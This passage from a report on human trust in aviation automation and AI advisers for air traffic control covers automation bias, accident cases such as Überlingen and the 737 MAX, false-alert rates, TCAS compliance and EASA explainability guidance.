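Experiments outside aviation give mixed evidence of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker effects. Some of the reported bias may therefore have arisen because participants had little reason to check the AI's output.

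*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found modest effects in an aircraft-identification experiment that compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants identified an aircraft, then saw advice and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was at most 9% in both groups. But this design measures only commission errors.

Expertise does not reliably protect against over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For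 very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Controllers will be in a similar position when an AI adviser makes its first error after weeks of sound proposals.

Over-reliance also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a controller can accept a proposal with one click but must type in her own solution, the interface makes over-reliance more likely.

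The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and colleagues in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% because people trusted wrong answers, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying them for accuracy barely helped, so incentives may do little to counter over-trust. The participants were not aviation professionals, but a controller who no longer notices that she is unsure loses her main reason to check the AI's advice.

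### Losing the picture, then the skill

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Controllers call this "having the picture", and they build it partly by working out in their heads where each aircraft will be in a few minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says AI can now predict trajectories and resolve conflicts so that controllers don't have to do this. That saves effort, but the framework also lists a possible failure in which the AI's proposal solves one conflict and creates another. A controller who hasn't worked out the trajectories may not notice it.

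The loss does most harm when the person suddenly has to take over. A literature review by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, emphasises keeping pilots aware of the situation during such handovers. A controller who has worked a sector by hand knows which aircraft is climbing and which pilot has asked to avoid a storm. If the adviser fails, a controller who has only been accepting its proposals has to find this out while the aircraft keep moving.

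Pilots lose skill more slowly than awareness, but they also take longer to regain it. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a November warning from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American safety group for private and other non-airline flying. The committee said that over-reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.

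Among airline pilots, thinking skills may be more at risk than hand-flying. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) covered a simulator study of 16 pilots by Casner and colleagues. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They usually noticed that something was wrong, but many had trouble working out the cause and deciding what to do. The study was small and tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so it is better evidence that troubleshooting was weak than that it had declined. Still, it raises a serious concern for controllers, because resolving conflicts between aircraft is almost entirely a thinking skill.

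Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who then get less practice. An AI adviser that solved routine conflicts between aircraft would leave the controller to handle storms and emergencies, which require the skills she used to maintain by solving routine conflicts herself. As she loses confidence in her own solutions, she may also rely on the adviser more.

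### Asiana 214, Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

Three well-known accidents show how these problems combine in real operations. All three involved conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than machine learning. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as users, and the accidents support that view.

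On 6 July 2013, a captain new to the Boeing 777 was flying Asiana flight 214 on a visual approach to San Francisco, with an instructor beside him. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft was too high, and he selected an autopilot mode that began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the autothrottle from adjusting the engines to maintain speed, but the captain believed it would still do so. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the 137-knot target. The crew began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

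The NTSB blamed the crew for inadequately monitoring the airspeed and listed reliance on automation among the likely reasons, along with workload, fatigue and expectation. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described a complicated system inadequately, and that Asiana's policies did little to encourage pilots to fly by hand. The captain's trust in the autothrottle was reasonable for most of its modes but wrong for the one in use, so it lacked what Lee and See call specificity.

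On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic at night, making its speed readings wrong for less than a minute. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected because the readings disagreed. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the pilot flying then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings lost most of their lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

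This accident is weaker evidence of over-trust in automation, because the autopilot detected a problem and openly handed over control. But the handover came without warning, at night, near storms, and the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The stall warning then made matters worse by stopping when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept and starting again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

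In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on both flights a false reading triggered it repeatedly.

Boeing wrongly trusted pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and correct it promptly, and on that basis classified the hazard as no worse than "major" in normal flight. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the underlying sensor fault, which would also have set off several other alerts at once. A US House committee reported in 2020 that official guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond, while one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten. Airline pilots were even less likely to respond in time, because Boeing had left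 MCAS out of their manuals.

The day before the first aircraft crashed, a different crew had met the same fault on it. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim that MCAS used and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew in the second accident knew about MCAS and also switched off the trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. So pilots could sometimes provide the backup Boeing had counted on, but far less reliably than its assessment required. Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, cites the investigations as evidence that a compromised safety culture can lead to disaster even in a company with excellent engineers and a strong record.

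### What carries over to learned systems

As with the 737 MAX, an applicant seeking approval for the conflict-resolution adviser may argue that the tool's errors are less than catastrophic because a controller will catch them. The 737 MAX accidents, the most directly relevant case, show that regulators should ask for that claim to be tested with realistic faults, including the confusion such faults cause elsewhere on the display.

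Air France 447 is relevant to runtime monitors because they hand control to a person when conditions become unfamiliar, which is often when taking over is hardest. A monitor that switches off the adviser near storms could work correctly and still leave a controller to separate twelve aircraft at an especially difficult time.

The lesson of the Asiana crash applies only partly to learned systems. Engineers could state exactly when the autothrottle would stop controlling speed, so better manuals and training could correct the captain's belief, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for when a neural network will misplace a runway. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that however much theory pilots learn, they will not be able to follow a learned system's calculations unless the system also provides some explanation. Over-trust in learned systems may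 therefore be harder to correct than over-trust in the autothrottle.

### When a human in the loop can catch an error

A person can catch an AI error only if they have independent evidence against the AI's answer. The pilots with the false fire warning had five other indicators, and those diverting from Hamburg could have asked a controller about traffic. If a controller's display and the AI adviser use the same corrupted position feed, the controller has nothing to check the advice against. The evidence must also be quick to use, and a long handbook takes too long to consult during take-off.

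She also needs a reason to look at that evidence. Forming her own view before seeing the proposal would help, as it seems to have helped the pilots who ignored the recommendation of Hanover, but it would lose much of the time the adviser was supposed to save.

Then she needs time to act. Suppose she accepts a turn that puts two airliners on a head-on course at the same altitude, each flying at 480 knots. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute, and she has to correct the error before they are five miles apart. If a radio call takes 10 seconds, the pilot takes another 10 to respond, and a 1,000-foot descent takes 30, she has to start speaking at least 50 seconds before the aircraft reach that limit.

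| Distance apart when the turn puts them in conflict | Time until five miles apart | Time left to notice and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nautical miles | 131 seconds | 81 seconds |
| 30 nautical miles | 94 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 20 nautical miles | 56 seconds | 6 seconds |

A controller who is watching that part of the sector has a good chance of catching the error at 40 miles, but at 20 miles she would almost have to be expecting it. A safety assessment should therefore take its catch rate from trials with the same amount of warning as the case being assessed, because a single average for all proposals would hide the dangerous cases.

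Controllers see timing as important. For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) held workshops with expert controllers to find out what they would accept from an adaptive assistant. The requirements cover when control may pass between controller and assistant, how far ahead controllers can preview the assistant's actions, and which tasks they may delegate.

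Finally, the person needs the skill and the means to correct the problem. The Ethiopian pilots identified the cause but could not move the tail, and the crew of Air France 447 had a flyable aircraft but lacked the training to recover it. Adding people doesn't guarantee success either, since the supervising instructor at San Francisco also noticed the falling speed too late.

If any of these conditions is missing, the safety assessment should give the human check little or no credit. When a conflict leaves the controller only six seconds, the air traffic provider could use a conventional program to test each proposal before she sees it, or stop the adviser from making proposals so late.

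## How under-trust arises and what harm it does

A controller can trust a system too little and ignore it when it is right. This often starts with false alerts, which are hard to avoid because real conflicts between aircraft are rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a conflict alert catches 99% of real conflicts and sounds falsely in 1% of safe encounters, and one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict. In 100,000 encounters there are 100 conflicts, and the alert catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe encounters. The probability that an alert is true is therefore

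P(conflict | alert) = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The other 91% of alerts are false because safe encounters far outnumber conflicts. If one encounter in ten were a conflict, 92% of the same system's alerts would be true.

A developer can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, the level of predicted danger at which the alert sounds, but the alert will then miss more conflicts. The table applies signal detection theory to this example, with sensitivity (d′) fixed at 4.65 and only the threshold changing.

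| Threshold | Conflicts caught, of 100 | False alerts in 100,000 encounters | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9 | 5,900 | 2% |
| Original | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Higher | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Very high | 82 | 10 | 89% |

The higher threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alerts but misses five more conflicts than the original. If controllers acted on every alert, the original threshold would be safer. But if its many false alerts led them to ignore one true alert in ten, they would act on only 89 of the 100 conflicts, fewer than the 94 they would act on if they heeded every alert at the higher threshold. The best threshold therefore depends on how controllers respond to the alerts. To reduce both misses and false alerts, the developer has to give the alerting system better information, such as the altitude at which each aircraft will level off.

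An alert that is correct only 9% of the time is still useful, because it means the risk is 90 times higher than usual. A controller who ignores it because it is probably false makes a serious but understandable mistake.

### When double-checking cancels the benefit

Under-trust in the conflict-resolution adviser is more likely to show up as unnecessary checking. Suppose a controller needs 25 seconds to solve a conflict herself, 8 seconds to read a proposal and 20 seconds to check it thoroughly. In clear weather, an improved adviser gives one unsound proposal in 500, which is too few to justify a thorough check under the penalties used earlier. If she checks every proposal anyway, each conflict takes her 28 seconds, longer than solving it herself. If she checks thoroughly only near storms, where one conflict in ten occurs, the average falls to 10 seconds.

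Thorough checking was worth the time with the original adviser, because one in 50 of its proposals was unsound. On these figures the adviser would save her no time, but the fault would be the adviser's rather than hers.

### The cry-wolf debate

False alerts can make people slower or less likely to respond to true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots on a tracking task similar to flying while a display alerted them to possible traffic conflicts. As false alarms became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better at the tracking task. They may have shifted their attention to the tracking task because it did more good there, which is reasonable except when an alert is true.

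Frequent false alerts do not always make working controllers less responsive to true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks from 497 conflict alerts at US en route centres. It classified each alert as true or false and looked for a change in the aircraft's path that would show the controller had responded. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and they had no more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

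This last finding may explain why the field and laboratory results differ. Controllers watch the traffic continuously, so many had probably seen the conflict themselves. The study is therefore good evidence that false alerts need not make controllers unsafe, but weaker evidence that controllers still trust the alerts. If an AI adviser took over looking for conflicts, controllers would depend more on its warnings, and a cry-wolf effect could do more harm.

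False alerts were also more common in some other operations. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated how many alerts at US facilities were nuisances, based on how long they lasted and how often and when controllers responded.

| Alert | En route | Near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

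A nuisance alert can be correct. For example, a correct alert about a conflict may not help a controller who has already told a pilot to turn. The method may also count some true alerts as nuisances if controllers wrongly ignored them. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) recommended changing both how alerts are calculated and how they are presented to controllers.

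The most extreme figures come from upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false. Controllers there had other, accurate tools for anticipating conflicts, such as warnings when an aircraft left its route or cleared altitude. But the paper warns that if a frequently false alert sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard those as well. Their distrust would then lack specificity, because it would extend to functions that work.

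### Korean Air 801 and the warning that was switched off

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill while approaching Guam at night in rain. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* reports that 228 of the 254 people on board died. According to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the NTSB found that the captain had not briefed the approach properly, became preoccupied with an unusable guidance signal and descended below the required altitudes. It also found that the other two crew members failed to monitor and challenge him effectively, and that fatigue and inadequate training contributed.

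The controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which compares an aircraft's altitude with the lowest safe altitude for its position and alerts controllers if it is too low. But the FAA had deliberately inhibited the system at Guam. The NTSB calculated that the warning would otherwise have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, leaving enough time for the controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to climb. It listed the inhibition as a contributing cause.

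The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes how staff restricted Guam's minimum safe altitude warning, which had been producing numerous nuisance alerts. In 1993, they prepared new software settings that limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which switched it off across almost all of Guam's airspace. Local, regional and technical staff reportedly agreed to use the settings until they found a better solution, but investigators found no record of the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995. An evaluation that July noted that the warning was inhibited, but a new software version in 1996 kept the same restriction.

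After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings and restored the warning within 17 days, although it still produced an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, controllers would have received about 16,000 nuisance alerts in the two and a half years when the warning was off. The staff were right to consider most alerts worthless, but a system that gives thousands of false warnings can still prevent a crash. They could have disabled the warning only in the areas that produced the most nuisance alerts, or set a date for restoring it.

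The NTSB concluded that the warning would probably have alerted the controller. That is plausible, but less certain if he had been hearing 18 or more false warnings a day. The NTSB also found that he had not monitored the flight after handing it to the tower. He therefore needed the warning, but he might have been slow to act on it.

When the FAA checked its installations beyond Guam, it found that the settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not match a new radar. Test flights then revealed an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about. An organisation that disables an AI system's warnings therefore needs to record the decision and review it regularly, or later staff may assume that the warnings still work.

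### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance advice

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is the pilots' last automated defence against a mid-air collision. It first warns them of nearby traffic. If it predicts a collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their advisories so that the aircraft move apart.

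Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) provide the most recent large set of figures in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, though the data are from before July 2020. Working for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, they examined 1,176 advisories that radar recorded over 12 months. They assessed pilots' responses after eight seconds in two ways. The strict method tested whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The other method allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration.

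| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The difference in opposite responses comes mainly from advisories to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. The pilot takes five seconds to react, and a normal response then slows the climb by about 480 feet per minute each second. Three seconds into the response, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The strict method counts this as flying the wrong way, although the pilot is doing what TCAS asked.

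Even on the fairer measure, pilots correctly followed only 29% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories after eight seconds. In close encounters with these advisories, vertical separation averaged about 460 feet in the seven cases where pilots followed the instruction and about 280 feet in the 26 where they did not respond. These samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

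The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so the figures don't measure distrust. One likely reason is that many advisories seem unnecessary. About two-thirds were instructions to level off. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), by the same researchers, explains that these instructions typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet from another aircraft. TCAS predicts a collision from the aircraft's speeds, but the pilot knows that the autopilot is about to level off. Some pilots reportedly wait until they reach their assigned altitude before responding.

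Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots complied poorly with advisories at high altitude as well as low. This is evidence against another common explanation, that pilots ignore advisories when they can see the other aircraft. That should happen mostly at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly.

Pilots also have little chance to learn from experience, because they received only one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Their trust has to come mostly from training, which is uneven. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a study of pilots, reports that training covers less common advisories, such as those that make the aircraft cross paths vertically, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

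*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied throughout in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Flying the manoeuvre automatically increased full compliance but gave much worse results for one type of climb advisory.

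Some pilots turn the advisories off by switching TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic warnings. They typically do this during approaches to parallel runways, to avoid unwanted advisories about aircraft they can see. Michalski and Drozdowski excluded low-altitude flight from their count and still found the restricted mode on 696 of 122,068 airline flights. They believe most of these crews had selected it by mistake, so the count is also weak evidence of distrust.

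*Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, lists failure to follow advisories among Europe's top five operational hazards. The airline association IATA planned to add the fairer measure to its safety dashboard in 2025, which would let participating airlines track their own crews. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace and another that helps crews fly them correctly. Reducing unnecessary advisories may increase pilots' trust more than telling pilots to trust the advisories.

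### Überlingen and the question of whom to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

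- At 21:34:42, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
- Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.
- At 21:34:56, the Tupolev's pilot began to descend. In the same second, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
- Three seconds later, a copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
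- At 21:35:03, the controller repeated the instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.
- At 21:35:24, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot pointed this out too.

The aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard. According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. The BFU also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating the practice of having one controller work alone at night while another rested.

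The recorded conversation contains little evidence that distrust of TCAS caused the accident. Nobody said that TCAS was wrong. The crew had two conflicting instructions and had already begun to follow the first. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines were inconsistent, incomplete and partly contradictory. Under those rules, a pilot could have trusted TCAS completely and still believed that the controller had the final say.

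Both crews also had to follow the same rule. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet before they collided. If both crews had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If both had followed TCAS, the Boeing would have passed at least that far beneath the Tupolev. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. More trust in either source would have helped only if both crews had put the same one first.

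According to the Swiss aviation office's *Resolution advisories* (BAZL, 2025), pilots must now follow the collision avoidance system's instructions immediately, even when these contradict air traffic control. An air traffic provider that introduces an AI adviser has to settle similar questions in advance. If the adviser proposes a turn and the separate conflict alert then sounds, the controller should already know which to believe.

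### One bad error, unfamiliar advice and fear of blame

People may also abandon a good system after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive the human's errors more easily. The researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. But Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

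How much a single error should reduce trust depends on how much the operator already knows about the system. Under the rule used earlier for successful products, the chance of another success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the adviser's first four proposals are sound and the fifth is not, the estimate falls from 83% to 71%. If 196 of its first 200 proposals are sound and the next is not, the estimate falls only from 97.5% to 97.0%. It is therefore reasonable for a controller to become cautious after the early error, but an overreaction to give up on the adviser after the later one.

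How much trust she should lose also depends on the kind of error. A bad turn near a thunderstorm should reduce her trust near storms and leave it almost unchanged in clear weather. A strange error that no trained controller would make may deserve more weight than the formula gives it, because it could reveal a class of situations that the model handles badly.

Controllers may also reject sound advice because they would have solved the conflict differently. If a controller normally turns the northern aircraft and the system proposes descending the southern one, she has to check an unfamiliar plan when she already has one that works. Rejecting it may be quicker. Researchers have tried to avoid this by matching proposals to each controller's style.

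Fear of blame can also lead controllers to reject good proposals from an AI system. A controller who accepts a bad proposal may have to explain to investigators why she didn't check it, but if she rejects a good one and solves the conflict herself, probably nobody will notice. Employers can reduce this imbalance by making clear how they will judge reasonable reliance on the system, but pressing controllers to accept more proposals would push them towards over-trust.

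Fear for jobs can reduce reliance without reducing trust. A controller may reject proposals she believes are sound if she expects managers to use high acceptance rates as a reason to cut staff. Showing her more evidence of the adviser's accuracy could strengthen her resistance.

### When rejecting the AI is sound judgement

Rejecting a system's proposals counts as under-trust only if the evidence supports relying on the system more. Under the penalties used earlier, a controller should reject an unchecked proposal if it has more than a 1 in 51 chance of being unsound. By the rule of three, she would need to see about 150 independent proposals, all sound, to be 95% confident that the rate of unsound proposals is lower than that. After 20 sound proposals, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A controller who prefers her own solutions at that stage is being sensible, unless she has good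 evidence from elsewhere, such as trials in similar airspace.

The original adviser would fail this test even in clear weather, where one in 50 of its proposals is unsound. Near storms, where one in five is unsound, a controller would lose an average of 10 points by following a proposal unchecked and only 0.8 by rejecting it. A controller who ignores the adviser near storms unless she has time to check it therefore has well-calibrated trust, even though her acceptance rate would look poor.

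These sums hold only if the controller can safely solve the conflict herself and her choice doesn't depend on what someone else is doing. If she is overloaded, her own solution may be worse than the adviser's, and rejecting the adviser's becomes riskier. Neither condition holds for TCAS, because pilots have only seconds to respond and the other crew may be following a coordinated instruction. So it makes sense to give pilots little discretion over a proven system like TCAS and controllers much more over a new adviser.

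An air traffic provider can test whether controllers are rejecting the right proposals by reviewing both those they reject and those they accept. Of the 18 proposals that controller B rejected in the earlier example, eight (44%) were unsound, compared with two of the 82 she accepted. If she had rejected proposals indiscriminately, about 10% of each group would have been unsound. It would be wiser for her employer to find out what she noticed about those eight than to train her to accept more proposals.

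## What explanations and confidence displays do for trust

When a controller is right to reject a proposal, she has usually noticed something wrong with it. Designers can try to help her notice such problems by displaying the system's confidence level, the aircraft it took into account, or the reasons for choosing one turn over another. These displays are useful if they help her tell sound proposals from unsound ones. Most air traffic control experiments have measured whether controllers accepted, liked or understood the advice, rather than this ability.

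### What EASA requires of an explanation

In its 2024 guidance, EASA distinguishes explanations for people who use a system from explanations for people who build or investigate it. The first kind, operational explainability, means giving users clear, relevant information about how the AI reached its result, in suitable detail and in time for them to use it.

Tools that help developers and accident investigators understand an AI system would not help a controller who has half a minute to decide. A developer who wants to know why a runway detector chose a taxiway may use a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. An accident investigator needs recordings that reproduce the system's inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew in the right order. EASA wants recording to start automatically, before or when the AI does, and wants aircraft to store the data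 in crashworthy memory.

EASA adds no special requirement for operational explanations at Level 1A, where it expects people to work much as before. From Level 1B, the applicant must decide which outputs need explaining and make sure users can judge from the explanation whether a decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation might cover the AI's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs, its data sources and the context of its training. For the conflict-resolution adviser, the explanation could show the separation it aims for, the aircraft it considered and the age of its storm data.

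The level of detail should depend on the user's expertise, how urgent the situation is and how much the user trusts the system. Users should be able to ask for more detail. EASA also considers when to explain. The landing-gear example in the table is EASA's own.

| When | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Helps users interpret the system's behaviour later | Controllers learn that the adviser prefers turns to altitude changes |
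| Before an action | Avoids surprise and leaves time to respond | The crew learns that the AI is about to lower the landing gear |
| During an action | Keeps users informed of longer-term plans | A traffic manager sees why the AI is sending flights south of a storm |
| Afterwards | Covers urgent cases and answers questions | A controller asks why the adviser turned one aircraft rather than the other |

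EASA recognises that a good explanation can lower trust, for example by revealing a malfunction. It also suggests that users with little trust may want more detail before they accept a decision, and that explaining an action afterwards can reinforce trust. But a display that is merely persuasive could also get users to accept decisions and trust the system more, so a better test of an explanation is whether it helps them judge the decision.

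EASA also requires explanations to be valid but offers no way to show that they are. This matters because an explanation can look convincing while revealing little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues scrambled the parameters of image-recognition networks and found that some popular explanation methods still produced much the same maps.

### Showing how confident the system is

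The best evidence for a confidence display in the cockpit comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. They tested a neural-network decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite recoveries, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis may make a stall worse.

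Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The display was a trend graph that included recent levels, according to slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The study is small and 20 years old, but it is unusual in showing improvements in both calibration and flying.

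A confidence display can help a controller focus limited attention on the proposals that most need checking. Suppose the controller has time to check only 100 of the adviser's next 1,000 proposals thoroughly. On the earlier figures, 38 of the 1,000 are unsound, including 20 of the 100 made near storms.

| How she chooses 100 proposals to check | Unsound proposals among them |
|---|---|
| At random, knowing only the overall reliability | About 4 of 38 |
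| The 100 with the lowest stated confidence | 9 of 38 |
| The 100 made near storms | 20 of 38 |

In this example, the adviser's stated confidence is far too high near storms, so it helps less than a simple storm warning. A developer therefore needs to correct the confidence levels before displaying them, or show the conditions that make errors likely.

The controller also needs to know how to act on a confidence percentage. Under the penalties used earlier, she should follow a proposal unchecked only if it has more than a 98% chance of being sound, so a display reading "95%" should prompt her to check, even though it looks reassuring. EASA requires training to cover what users should do when a monitor shows low confidence or conditions outside the ODD. For a busy controller, a mark meaning "check this one" may be more useful than a number.

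Such marks need not appear all the time. The NDIA slides summarise a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada, who recommend giving people a cue only when their trust seems to need correcting. Every type of cue they tried improved calibration compared with giving no cue. An adviser could apply this by prompting a controller who accepts several low-confidence proposals within seconds. But quick acceptance doesn't prove over-trust, since she may have already solved those conflicts. Unnecessary prompts would be another kind of false alert.

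### Advice that matches the controller's own style

MUFASA, a project in Europe's air traffic research programme SESAR, studied whether controllers accept more advice if the automation solves conflicts the way they would. Researchers call this similarity strategic conformance.

*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) reports the main experiment. Researchers recorded 16 controllers resolving conflicts, then disguised the traffic and presented each controller's own solutions as automated advice. Controllers accepted this advice more often than advice in a different style, agreed with it more and responded faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

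Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied 14 Swedish controllers to find the reason for the earlier rejections. Each controller faced the same conflict four times, between two aircraft on perpendicular tracks, with other traffic present. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of the study's four definitions of consistency. Some of the rejections may therefore reflect controllers' inconsistency rather than dislike of automation.

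The follow-up found little benefit from conformance. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals modelled on their own solutions and 12 of 18 modelled on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals of both kinds. Two people said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

The researchers had told all participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. It was therefore reasonable to accept all the advice, so the experiment could not show whether conformance helps people recognise bad advice.

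Conformance could well make bad advice harder to recognise. Suppose a controller working alone chooses an unsafe solution once in 200 conflicts, while an ordinary adviser does so once in 50. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 10,000 conflicts, and when just one is wrong, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. An adviser that copied her perfectly would be wrong only a quarter as often as the ordinary one. But it would make the same errors as she does, so comparing its proposals with her own solutions would never reveal them, and she would follow an unsafe proposal once in 200 conflicts.

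Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance can reproduce human errors. They suggest that automation could match the controller's style at first, then move gradually towards better solutions as she comes to trust it. This might ease its introduction, but a good record of copying her solutions is poor evidence that its unfamiliar ones are sound. She would need to see how those turn out too. Personalised advice could also complicate handovers, because the next controller has to understand solutions made in someone else's style.

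### MAHALO and ARTIMATION

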